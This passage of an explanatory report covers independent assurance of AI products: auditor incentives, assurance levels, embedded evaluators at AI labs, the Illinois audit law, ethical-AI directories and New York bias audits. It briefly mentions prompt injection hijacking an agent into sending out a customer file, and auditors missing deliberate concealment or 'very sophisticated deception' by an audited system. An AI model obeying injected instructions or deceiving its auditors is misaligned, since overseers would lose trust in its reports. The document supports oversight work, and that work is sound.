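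Delve denies all this. It told critics that it does not issue compliance reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported that Delve's founders, Kaushik and Kocalar, called the posts "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower". The startup accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its programme, which Kocalar described as "parting ways".

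These remain accusations. IANS Research reported them with the words "if accurate". Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, found them specific enough to take seriously but had not verified them. Y Combinator's decision doesn't show that they are true either, since an accelerator may drop a company for many reasons.

If auditors are responsible for the opinions, as Delve says in its defence, the auditor's name matters more to a buyer than the name of the software that organised the evidence. An auditor who gets most of its work through one compliance platform also has a reason to please the company that runs it, even if everyone is honest. The wholesaler can check who signed a report, whether it was signed after the testing period ended, how many records the auditor sampled, and whether the report lists any exceptions. If the report was produced quickly and cheaply and lists no exceptions,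 it is worth calling the auditor.

### Does it matter who chooses and pays the examiner?

The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where each of the larger polluting plants had to hire a private auditor to measure its emissions and report to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

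About half of the plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, the randomly assigned auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors under the old system reported many readings just below the legal limit. For particles in the air, they reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors in the reformed group were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

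The plants received all the changes together, so the experiment can't show exactly how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central fund or the repeat measurements. But it is strong evidence that the customer's influence over the auditor was a large part of the problem, since the auditors came from the same profession and used the same instruments.

The lesson about incentives should carry over to AI security, though the size of the effect may not. A laboratory that hopes a guardrail vendor will hire it again next year has the same reason to please that vendor as an auditor in Gujarat had to please a factory. However, Gujarat's factories had to be audited, while a vendor that dislikes a randomly assigned laboratory can go without a test unless its customers, an insurer or the law requires one.

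Testing an AI product is also harder than measuring smoke. Two engineers at the same chimney should get similar readings, but two honest red teams may get very different results because one has a cleverer idea. Cotra (2026) similarly argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI may be premature, because companies rarely make standardised claims that could be cleanly proved or disproved, and there are no settled methods for measuring that risk.

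Prompt injection is easier to measure than loss of control, and testers could adapt Gujarat's repeat measurements to it. A laboratory's red team could save every attack, along with the version of the product it tested. A second laboratory, chosen at random, could then replay a sample and check the results. This would catch a laboratory that invented or understated its figures, but not one that chose weak attacks. To detect that, the second laboratory would need time to try its own attacks.

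#### Seals that attract the wrong sellers

Another problem with checks that are easy to pass is that the sellers who most need to look respectable gain the most from a badge. Edelman (2011) showed this in *Adverse selection in online "trust" certifications and search results*. Websites could pay the company TRUSTe to display its privacy seal. Edelman compared lists of certified sites with ratings from SiteAdvisor. That service used automated visitors to download each site's programs and give it an email address to see whether spam followed.

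SiteAdvisor marked 5.4% of TRUSTe-certified sites as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of all the sites it tested. The gap remained when Edelman looked only at complex commercial sites, so the type of site doesn't fully explain it. The Better Business Bureau was stricter than TRUSTe about applicants for its privacy seal and certified far fewer of them. Its certified sites were marked untrustworthy slightly less often than average.

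The study is observational, so it doesn't show that the seal made anyone behave worse. Almost 95% of the certified sites were fine. TRUSTe checked privacy policies, while SiteAdvisor looked for spam and unwanted software. That mismatch makes the comparison a little unfair to TRUSTe, but a very similar one arises when a buyer treats an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as proof that a guardrail works.

TRUSTe's checks were lax in at least one respect. In 2014 it settled a US Federal Trade Commission complaint alleging that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised.

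Nobody seems to have repeated Edelman's comparison for AI certificates, which are too new and too few for such a comparison. His result is more likely to recur with cheap badges that require only documents than with demanding tests that some applicants fail. Certifiers can help buyers tell the two apart by publishing how many applicants they have rejected and how many certificates they have withdrawn.

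### Levels of assurance and conflicts of interest

A buyer who hears that an AI company "passed an audit" can't tell whether the auditors spent two weeks questioning a chatbot or a year reading the company's records. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish between such audits. The costs are their own rough estimates for audits of leading AI developers.

| Level | Length | Estimated cost | What auditors can see | What they could still miss |
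|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | One system from the outside, and selected documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any concealment |
| AAL-2 | Several months or more | $1 million or more | Parts of several systems' insides, internal records and staff | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | All models, records and safety decisions | Very sophisticated deception |
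| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Everything, with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1, auditors largely take the company's word for what they can't see. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, for example by repeating some of the company's internal tests and confirming that the model they examined is the one customers use. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier model developers and AAL-2 as an early goal for the leading ones. According to the paper, as of January 2026 nobody could yet carry out an audit at either of the two higher levels.

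The levels describe how sure the auditors are of their conclusions, not how safe the company is. An AAL-2 audit might find, with fair confidence, that a developer's security is poor. A buyer needs to know both the level and the conclusion, and should be suspicious of a company that advertises only the level.

Few guardrail startups could afford an audit at these prices. DataTribe puts the annual revenue of a startup raising a strong Series A round at about $3 million, and an AAL-1 audit would cost 10% to 20% of that. Auditing one narrow product should cost much less than auditing an AI laboratory, but a startup might still prefer to hire another engineer.

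#### Rules for auditors

Brundage and colleagues borrow many of their rules on conflicts of interest from financial auditing. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit, and other team members should disclose theirs. The fee must not depend on the result. People should wait out a cooling-off period before moving between an auditor and a company it audits, and an audit firm should keep its consulting business strictly separate. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for lenient terms.

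An audit firm should also avoid depending on one client for much of its income. Other fields often use a limit of 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A firm with annual revenue of $4 million would get 25% of its income from a single $1 million AAL-2 audit. According to the paper, the limit may have to be higher in AI because there are so few frontier developers to audit. Expert auditors without shares in AI companies are also hard to find, so people with recent ties to those companies might work on a narrow technical question under an independent lead.

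These rules reduce the pressure on an auditor but do not remove it. An auditor whose fee is fixed may still expect a friendly report to bring more work or continued access. The paper therefore calls for research into ways of paying auditors that don't rely on the audited company, with the aim of making progress by the end of 2026. At AAL-3, it would require someone other than the audited company to pay. It also proposes a public body that inspects auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, like the one the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal.

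Some of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, all of which could gain work or influence if auditing spreads. The paper lists these affiliations and states that contributors do not necessarily endorse every claim. The strictest rules it proposes would limit what such organisations could earn from any one developer, which makes the proposal more believable than if it only called for more audits.

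### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Evaluators who work within AI laboratories now have the deepest access of any outsiders. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, now had "employee-like access". The company argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, so evaluators should read the material and share their conclusions.

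Six METR employees have desks and company equipment at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that they can publish their findings and that Anthropic has no veto. But Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive information.

Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed the drawback of that condition. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The agreement let METR disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing,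 which they can't learn from most commissioned tests.

Redactions had mattered much less earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. How useful a right to publish is depends on the question being studied, and the November question concerned Anthropic's core commercial secrets.

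A committee of British MPs asked Anthropic for the basis of the redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied but refused to give even the committee the full report. White accepted that this makes it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

METR's access to a private Anthropic report produced a correction that outsiders could not have made. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less definite in the private version of the same report, where it gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed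 readers better than "less than two". The original statement was accurate, but readers of the public version could not tell how close the figure was to two.

Not everyone accepts that METR is independent enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some laboratory staff. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw, and that its authority at Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic wishes.

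Gyges's stronger point is about authority. A bank's supervisors can demand documents and impose penalties, and the bank can't make them leave, whereas METR can only report that someone refused. METR is in a better financial position than a hired red team because it is a nonprofit that takes donations, though AI companies have also given it access to models and tokens for its work. The social ties are a weakness, but they don't show that METR's conclusions are wrong, and a friendly evaluator would be unlikely to have put the redactions at the top of its report.

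In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced its own arrangement with four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI, while METR's access at Anthropic resembles an employee's. All four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information, as Anthropic can, and can also ask an assessor to delay publication.

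Both companies use several evaluators. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, though its evaluators other than METR get less access and more limited rights to publish. Using several evaluators brings in more kinds of expertise and makes a shared blind spot less likely. But if each sees only its own area, they may all miss a problem that falls between two areas. METR's broader access at Anthropic lets its team of six follow a question across areas, if they have time. METR works with both companies, so the two arrangements are less separate than they appear, and if METR misunderstood a risk, it could make the same mistake at both.

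None of this shows whether a hidden instruction will hijack the wholesaler's agent. METR's November report was about the speed of research, and the evaluators mostly study dangers to society as a whole. Their work does show what serious access involves and how much a company can keep secret even after granting it.

### What the Illinois law requires, and what it omits

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large frontier AI developers. These developers must be audited every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Voluntary audits attract mainly the companies that expect to pass, a problem that such a law solves.

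The audit duty applies only to those large developers. It does not cover a startup that sells guardrails or a wholesaler that connects an agent to its customer database. Buyers of AI security products may therefore learn something from an audit about the underlying model, but nothing about the security product itself.

Yearly audits are also infrequent for a technology that changes this quickly. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks after Fable 5.1. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each audit to list the conditions under which its conclusions hold, so that a major change triggers a new review.

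A compliance audit can cover only what the rules cover. Brundage and colleagues examined how well laws in California and New York that rely on published safety plans and incident reports address four kinds of risk. They found that both laws fully cover information security risks, such as the theft of a model's weights, but only partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour. Neither law covers harms such as emotional dependence on AI.

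Experience with financial auditing suggests that a legal duty to be audited may not be enough. Audits failed at Enron and the German payments company Wirecard, and Brundage and colleagues link such failures to auditors who earned most of their revenue from a few large clients. If developers in Illinois choose and pay their own auditors without further safeguards, the results from Gujarat suggest that some reports will be too favorable.

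### Why vendors should still do much of the testing

A vendor can test a new version of its guardrail the day its engineers finish it, while an outside auditor may need weeks to agree a contract. When someone publishes a new attack, customers want to know the same day whether their product stops it, and they can't learn that from an independent report written months earlier, even an excellent one.

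Vendors also have access that they may never give to anyone else. Their engineers can read the code, see which attacks customers reported, and change the product to find out why it failed. Outsiders who work only through the normal interface have to guess. Giving outsiders more access also increases the number of people who could leak sensitive details.

Expertise is also scarce. Brundage and colleagues worry about how few people are qualified to audit frontier AI, and many of those people work for the companies that need auditing. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. An independent examiner who doesn't know how to attack a language model may be more reassuring but less useful than a vendor's own specialists.

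Vendor-led work is often the best kind available for finding and fixing problems. A vendor may be more candid with a tester it hired, and one that expects every flaw to become public might ask for an easier test. Brundage and colleagues describe how companies and the testers who break into their networks often work together, fixing weaknesses as they find them instead of waiting for a final verdict.

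Assurance that a vendor provides or pays for is less useful for convincing buyers who don't know the vendor, but vendors can improve it at little expense. They can register tests in advance, name the testers, disclose the fee, let the red team choose its methods, and publish bad results with the date of each fix. Buyers have more reason to believe a vendor that does all this, largely because it has given up some control over its image.

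Even a small customer like the wholesaler has some bargaining power before it signs. It can ask for a two-week trial with permission to attack the product, using a testing tool that the vendor doesn't own (OpenAI, for example, now owns Promptfoo). It can also ask for notice whenever the vendor changes the underlying model or loosens the default settings. If several of the vendor's customers each contributed a few thousand dollars, they could hire a red team themselves, choose the attacks and own the report.

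## How are providers of ethical AI services vetted, and what does the vetting show?

Directories of ethical AI firms mostly check whether a firm belongs in the field and seldom check whether its product works. These firms sell tools or advice to make other companies' AI fairer, safer, easier to explain or compliant with the law. Some also sell AI security, but many of the problems they work on involve no attacker. For example, the wholesaler might hire one of these firms to find out whether the software that screens its job applicants is unfair to older people.

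### The Ethical AI Database

Abhinav Raghunathan created the Ethical AI Database (EAIDB), a directory of startups, around the time of a master's degree in data science at the University of Pennsylvania. In *The Ethical AI Startup Ecosystem 01*, Raghunathan (2022) wrote that founders, investors and policymakers needed a clearer view of a young industry. The database covers firms that make existing AI systems more ethical and firms whose products reduce bias or unfairness in society.

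In 2022 it had five categories: data services, model monitoring, audits and compliance, industry-specific products, and open-source tools. It later had eight, including AI security and consulting. It listed more than 140 firms in June 2022 and more than 200 by September 2023 (Corliss, 2023, *Ethical AI Groups Spring Up Around the World*).

Raghunathan also reported that 28 of the listed firms were active in 2016 and 153 in 2022, a rise of 446%. That probably exaggerates the field's growth. The database focuses on companies founded after 2015, so few of them could have been active in 2016, and firms that closed before the list was compiled may be missing.

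The database has close ties to Benhamou Global Ventures (BGV), a venture capital firm. Raghunathan developed it with the Ethical AI Governance Group (EAIGG), a network of investors, executives and founders. In an article on BGV's website, Raghunathan also names BGV as a partner. EAIGG (2022) described BGV as a founding member when it announced its launch that April.

BGV also invests in ethical AI. It led a $2.1 million seed round for anch.AI, which sells software for managing ethical risks, according to CDO Magazine's *Former AI Sustainability Center anch.AI Secures US$2.1 Million in Seed Funding* (2023). Anna Fellander, who founded anch.AI, spoke at EAIGG's launch event and now heads its European branch. These links don't show that BGV influenced a listing, but Impact Entrepreneur's *Harnessing AI for Social Impact* reports that the database has helped listed firms find investors and customers.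 A buyer should therefore ask whether a directory's partners own shares in the firms it lists.

The database probably no longer gets regular updates. Raghunathan planned quarterly reports, but by 2023 they came out twice a year. The latest report with a public record covers the first half of 2024, and Raghunathan discussed it on a podcast from Enzai, which sells AI governance software. EAIGG is still active, but its announcement of a global expansion, EAIGG (2026), doesn't mention the database. Entries from 2024 may also describe companies that no longer exist in the same form. For example, Fiddler, a monitoring firm in the early listings, agreed in November 2026 to sell itself to CrowdStrike.

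### What "vetted" means

EAIDB has two levels of verification, according to Impact Entrepreneur's interview with Raghunathan. A firm is "indirectly verified" if there is enough evidence that it does responsible AI work. The evidence can include a research team working on fairness, a product that fits one of the categories, and how often the company posts about responsible AI on social media. For "direct verification", the EAIDB team meets the founders to discuss technical details and sometimes watches a demonstration.

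The team had directly verified about 45% of the database. If the database contained all the roughly 260 firms EAIDB was tracking, the team had met the founders of about 117 and judged the other 143 or so without meeting them. A meeting can expose a founder who doesn't understand the product. A demonstration shows that the product runs, but because the founder chooses the data, the demonstration is poor evidence that the product would find bias in the wholesaler's software.

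"Vetted" therefore means somebody checked whether the firm belongs on the list. EAIDB's description of its work, quoted in P2P Foundation's *EAIDB*, is consistent with this. It mentions sourcing, categorising and researching firms, but not testing what they sell.

Listed firms use their inclusion in EAIDB to promote themselves. Lumenova AI's *Joining Responsible AI Innovators in EAIDB* (2023) describes the company's inclusion to customers as a sign of its commitment to ethical AI and its role as a leader in AI governance. The five other "notable" startups it names seem to have been copied from the top of an alphabetical list: Abodoo, Abzu AI, Aeterna Labs, Akira AI and AlgoFace.

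UMNAI, another listed firm, calls EAIDB "the only publicly available, vetted database" of its kind. Lumenova and Impact Entrepreneur use the same phrase, which probably came from EAIDB, so its appearance on three websites is not independent confirmation of the claim.

A buyer can reasonably infer that a firm listed in the EAIDB directory sells something related to ethical AI and was fairly young when it joined, so the directory is useful for drawing up a list of candidates. A firm's absence means very little, because EAIDB leaves out companies that have raised money beyond a Series C, which may be the ones most likely to survive.

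Bernholz and Blake are more careful about what they promise in Stanford's *AI Civil Society Database*. They set out to list organisations that say they build or study tools for safer or more ethical AI, and wanted to test whether a small, closely connected group of people was behind hundreds of new organisations. They compiled the database from websites and news articles, mostly between July and November 2023, and recorded their decisions about whom to include.

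The Stanford list doesn't test products any more than EAIDB does, but it is clearly not a recommendation. Its question about connections is also useful to buyers, because two providers' recommendations of each other are less reassuring if the providers share a founder or funder.

### Why ethical services are harder to check

Testers can check whether a hidden instruction makes the wholesaler's agent send out a customer file, but fairness has no such simple test because people disagree about what it requires.

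Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for warehouse jobs at a wholesaler, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women hold the forklift licence that the work needs. A hiring tool that picks all the licence holders and no one else selects women at 60% of the men's rate. A tool that picks 40 men and 40 women selects both at the same rate, but it must reject at least ten men with licences and accept at least ten women without them. One provider might call the licence-based tool fair, and another might prefer the equal rates. A third might advise the wholesaler to drop the licence requirement and train people after hiring them.

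Which companies count as ethical is open to dispute. Raghunathan's article for BGV cites Flock Safety as an interesting case of responsible AI design. Flock sells number-plate cameras to police forces, and civil liberties groups have criticised it for enabling mass surveillance.

The wholesaler also finds out late, if ever, how well a hiring tool works. It can't check whether the tool rejected good workers, because it never sees the rejected applicants work. Complaints are a poor guide too, because rejected applicants usually can't tell whether software was involved.

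There is often no agreed test either. Some providers sell explanations of why a model made a decision, with methods such as LIME and Shapley values, which estimate how much each piece of information contributed. Raghunathan notes that experts dispute whether these methods really explain a model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that even the largest developers publish few results on tests of responsible AI, though almost all of them publish results on tests of capability.

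### Bias audits in New York

New York City has tried to standardize one ethical AI service, the bias audit. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must pay an independent auditor to check the tools for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

The audit compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, their selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the impact ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to report the ratio but sets no minimum, and it doesn't cover age or disability.

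#### Few audits to read

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers for audits and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because it applies only when a tool plays a large enough part in a decision, and employers judge that for themselves. Outsiders therefore can't tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law, a situation the study calls "null compliance".

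*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), the fullest study of the audits themselves, found 116 audits in 44 reports after hundreds of hours of searching. Three quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, and 16% used "test data", which the law allows when there are too few real records. Some auditors had filled in applicants' scores with a random number generator, so those scores could not show how the tool treats people.

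An employer can publish an audit based on real records pooled from many companies that use the same tool, with little or no data from its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues thought it likely that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had published results from the same analyses of HireVue's tools. But those employers may set different cutoff scores, so a tool could be fair at one and unfair at another.

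#### What the ratios can hide

In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and the calculations left those people out. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, so the women's rate is 0.9 times the men's, but another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and none advanced, the women's rate would be 45 / 150, or 0.3, and the ratio would fall to 0.6. If all 50 were women and advanced, the ratio would rise to almost 1.3.

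Gerchick and colleagues calculated that, in the audits that disclosed how many people were missing, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, which they accept is unlikely. The share was 28% when they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the others.

A critic and an employer can also summarize these audits very differently. In the 13 distinct reports from the *Null Compliance* study, 96% of the ratios were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. These figures differ partly because each audit reports many ratios. If an audit has 20 independent ratios, each with a 4% chance of being below 0.8, there is about a 56% chance that at least one will be. In small groups, some low ratios will be due to chance.

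For tools that give scores, the law compares the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) argues that this can't reliably detect bias. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio between the two shares is a perfect 1. But if the 20 highest scores all belong to men and the employer interviews only the top 20, no woman gets an interview. Filippi and colleagues worked at Holistic AI, which went on to produce a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, so an auditor can be required to use a measure it knows is weak.

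Some firms advertised their audit results as proof of fairness. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening was free of any bias, but the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

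*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect beyond the minimum, and how to interpret it. The rules also don't specify whether the audit covers the software alone or the whole hiring decision.

#### A regulator that rarely looked

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the city's AI hiring law, reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The State Comptroller's office found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff also called the city's helpline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

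The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. That is weak reassurance, because it relied on complaints and most callers couldn't get one through. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations but declined to set up a process for finding violations before anyone complains. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

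Enforcement may now be improving. The law firm WilmerHale warned clients in November that it expects the department to become more aggressive under its new commissioner, Sam Levine (*Don't Try This in New York City*, 2026). Stricter enforcement should produce more audits, but their quality will depend on the auditors and the required measures.

### Raising the standard of providers

Publishing detailed criteria can improve audits by letting buyers see what an auditor left out. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) provides such criteria for Local Law 144. They cover the required comparison of groups, as well as how the company manages the tool and whether it has assessed the risks. Auditors who use the same criteria should at least answer the same questions.

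The UK government has focused on the people who carry out AI assurance. In its September 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance, it proposed a consortium to develop a voluntary code of ethics, a list of the skills assessors need, and guidance on the information they should have access to. This work could later support a scheme to certify or register assessors. The government also promised an £11 million innovation fund, due to open in spring 2026. A voluntary code will help buyers more once someone can investigate firms that break it and publish the findings.

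ISO/IEC 42006, a standard published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, including the competence of their auditors. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in the UK, can check a certifier against it. A buyer should ask who accredited a provider's certifier, since unaccredited bodies can sell certificates too. Even an accredited certifier checks only how the provider is managed, so its certificate doesn't show that the provider's bias audits find bias.

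Individuals can also earn credentials, such as the AI Governance Professional certificate from the privacy association IAPP or the AI audit credential from ISACA, an association of technology auditors. Passing the exam is good evidence that someone knows the main laws and methods. But the credential holder may not do the wholesaler's audit, so the contract should name the people who will.

### Vetting an invented provider

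Suppose the wholesaler uses software to score applicants for warehouse jobs and wants an outside firm to check it for bias. Evenmark, an invented provider, offers to do this for $30,000. Evenmark says on its website that it "removes bias from hiring", belongs to a vetted database of ethical AI companies and has audited 60 tools.

The wholesaler ignores the database and asks Evenmark what its website means by "removes bias". Evenmark replies that it compares selection rates by sex, race and age, and that it can't promise to remove every unfair difference. This reply is less impressive than the website but much more useful, and the wholesaler has it written into the contract.

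Evenmark provides three complete reports with the clients' names removed, and says that nine of its 60 audits found a serious problem. The wholesaler would have been suspicious if none had. If one tool in ten had a serious problem that a competent auditor would find, the chance of 60 clean audits would be 0.9^60, or about 0.2%. The wholesaler also checks where the data came from, how many applicants had unknown characteristics, and how Evenmark dealt with those applicants.

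Evenmark lists its main shareholders and discloses that 4% of its income comes from training staff at the company that makes the scoring software. The wholesaler can accept this tie for a private check, but it should take legal advice before using the audit to comply with Local Law 144, which requires an independent auditor. The wholesaler would not accept an auditor that had helped build the software or shared a major investor with its maker.

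For the trial, the wholesaler prepares three copies of the scores from 2,000 past applications, with names and addresses removed. It leaves one copy unchanged. In another, it lowers the scores of the 400 applicants over 50, so that 80 of them pass instead of 120. In the last copy, men and women are equally likely to score above the median, but men get nearly all the highest scores. Evenmark doesn't know which copy is which.

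Evenmark finds the bias against older applicants but misses the problem among the top scores because it looked only at the median score. After the wholesaler explains this, Evenmark repeats the test using the score applicants need to get an interview, finds the gap and agrees to use that score in the full audit. The unchanged copy helps show whether Evenmark reports bias in everything it tests, though a warning there may be correct, since the original software could be biased.

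Evenmark suggests two satisfied clients as references. The wholesaler asks to speak to one client that received a bad report and one that left. It asks both what they changed because of the audit. If no client ever changed anything, the reports may have served mainly as publicity.

**Change of owner.** Many providers are small enough to be bought or run out of money. In the venture firm MMC's map of about 125 responsible AI companies, listed in Civic Tech Field Guide's *The Who's Who in Responsible AI*, about three quarters had either no outside investors or only the earliest rounds of funding. The wholesaler asks for 60 days' notice of a sale, the right to leave with a refund for unfinished work, and copies of its results and test methods. Evenmark must also delete the applicants' data before a new owner takes over, unless the wholesaler agrees otherwise.

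The wholesaler can negotiate over some weaknesses, but others should end the purchase.

| Subject | Acceptable with a condition | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | An exaggerated slogan that the provider corrects in writing | A promise to remove all bias that it won't define |
| Evidence | Reports with clients' names removed | Summaries only, or invented data presented as real results |
| Ownership and clients | A small, disclosed income from the software's maker | A fee that depends on the result, or a refusal to name the owners |
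| Trial | A subtle bias missed, then found with a better test | A large planted bias missed, or no trial allowed |
| References | Clients who ask to remain anonymous in public | No client willing to talk, even in private |
| Change of owner | A shorter notice period | A right to pass applicants' data to any new owner |

The wholesaler should start with the questions it can ask by email, because one bad answer may make a trial unnecessary. Preparing the three copies might take an employee several days, which is a lot for a $30,000 contract. But the wholesaler can reuse them, with new planted biases, when it considers another provider or when Evenmark gets a new owner.
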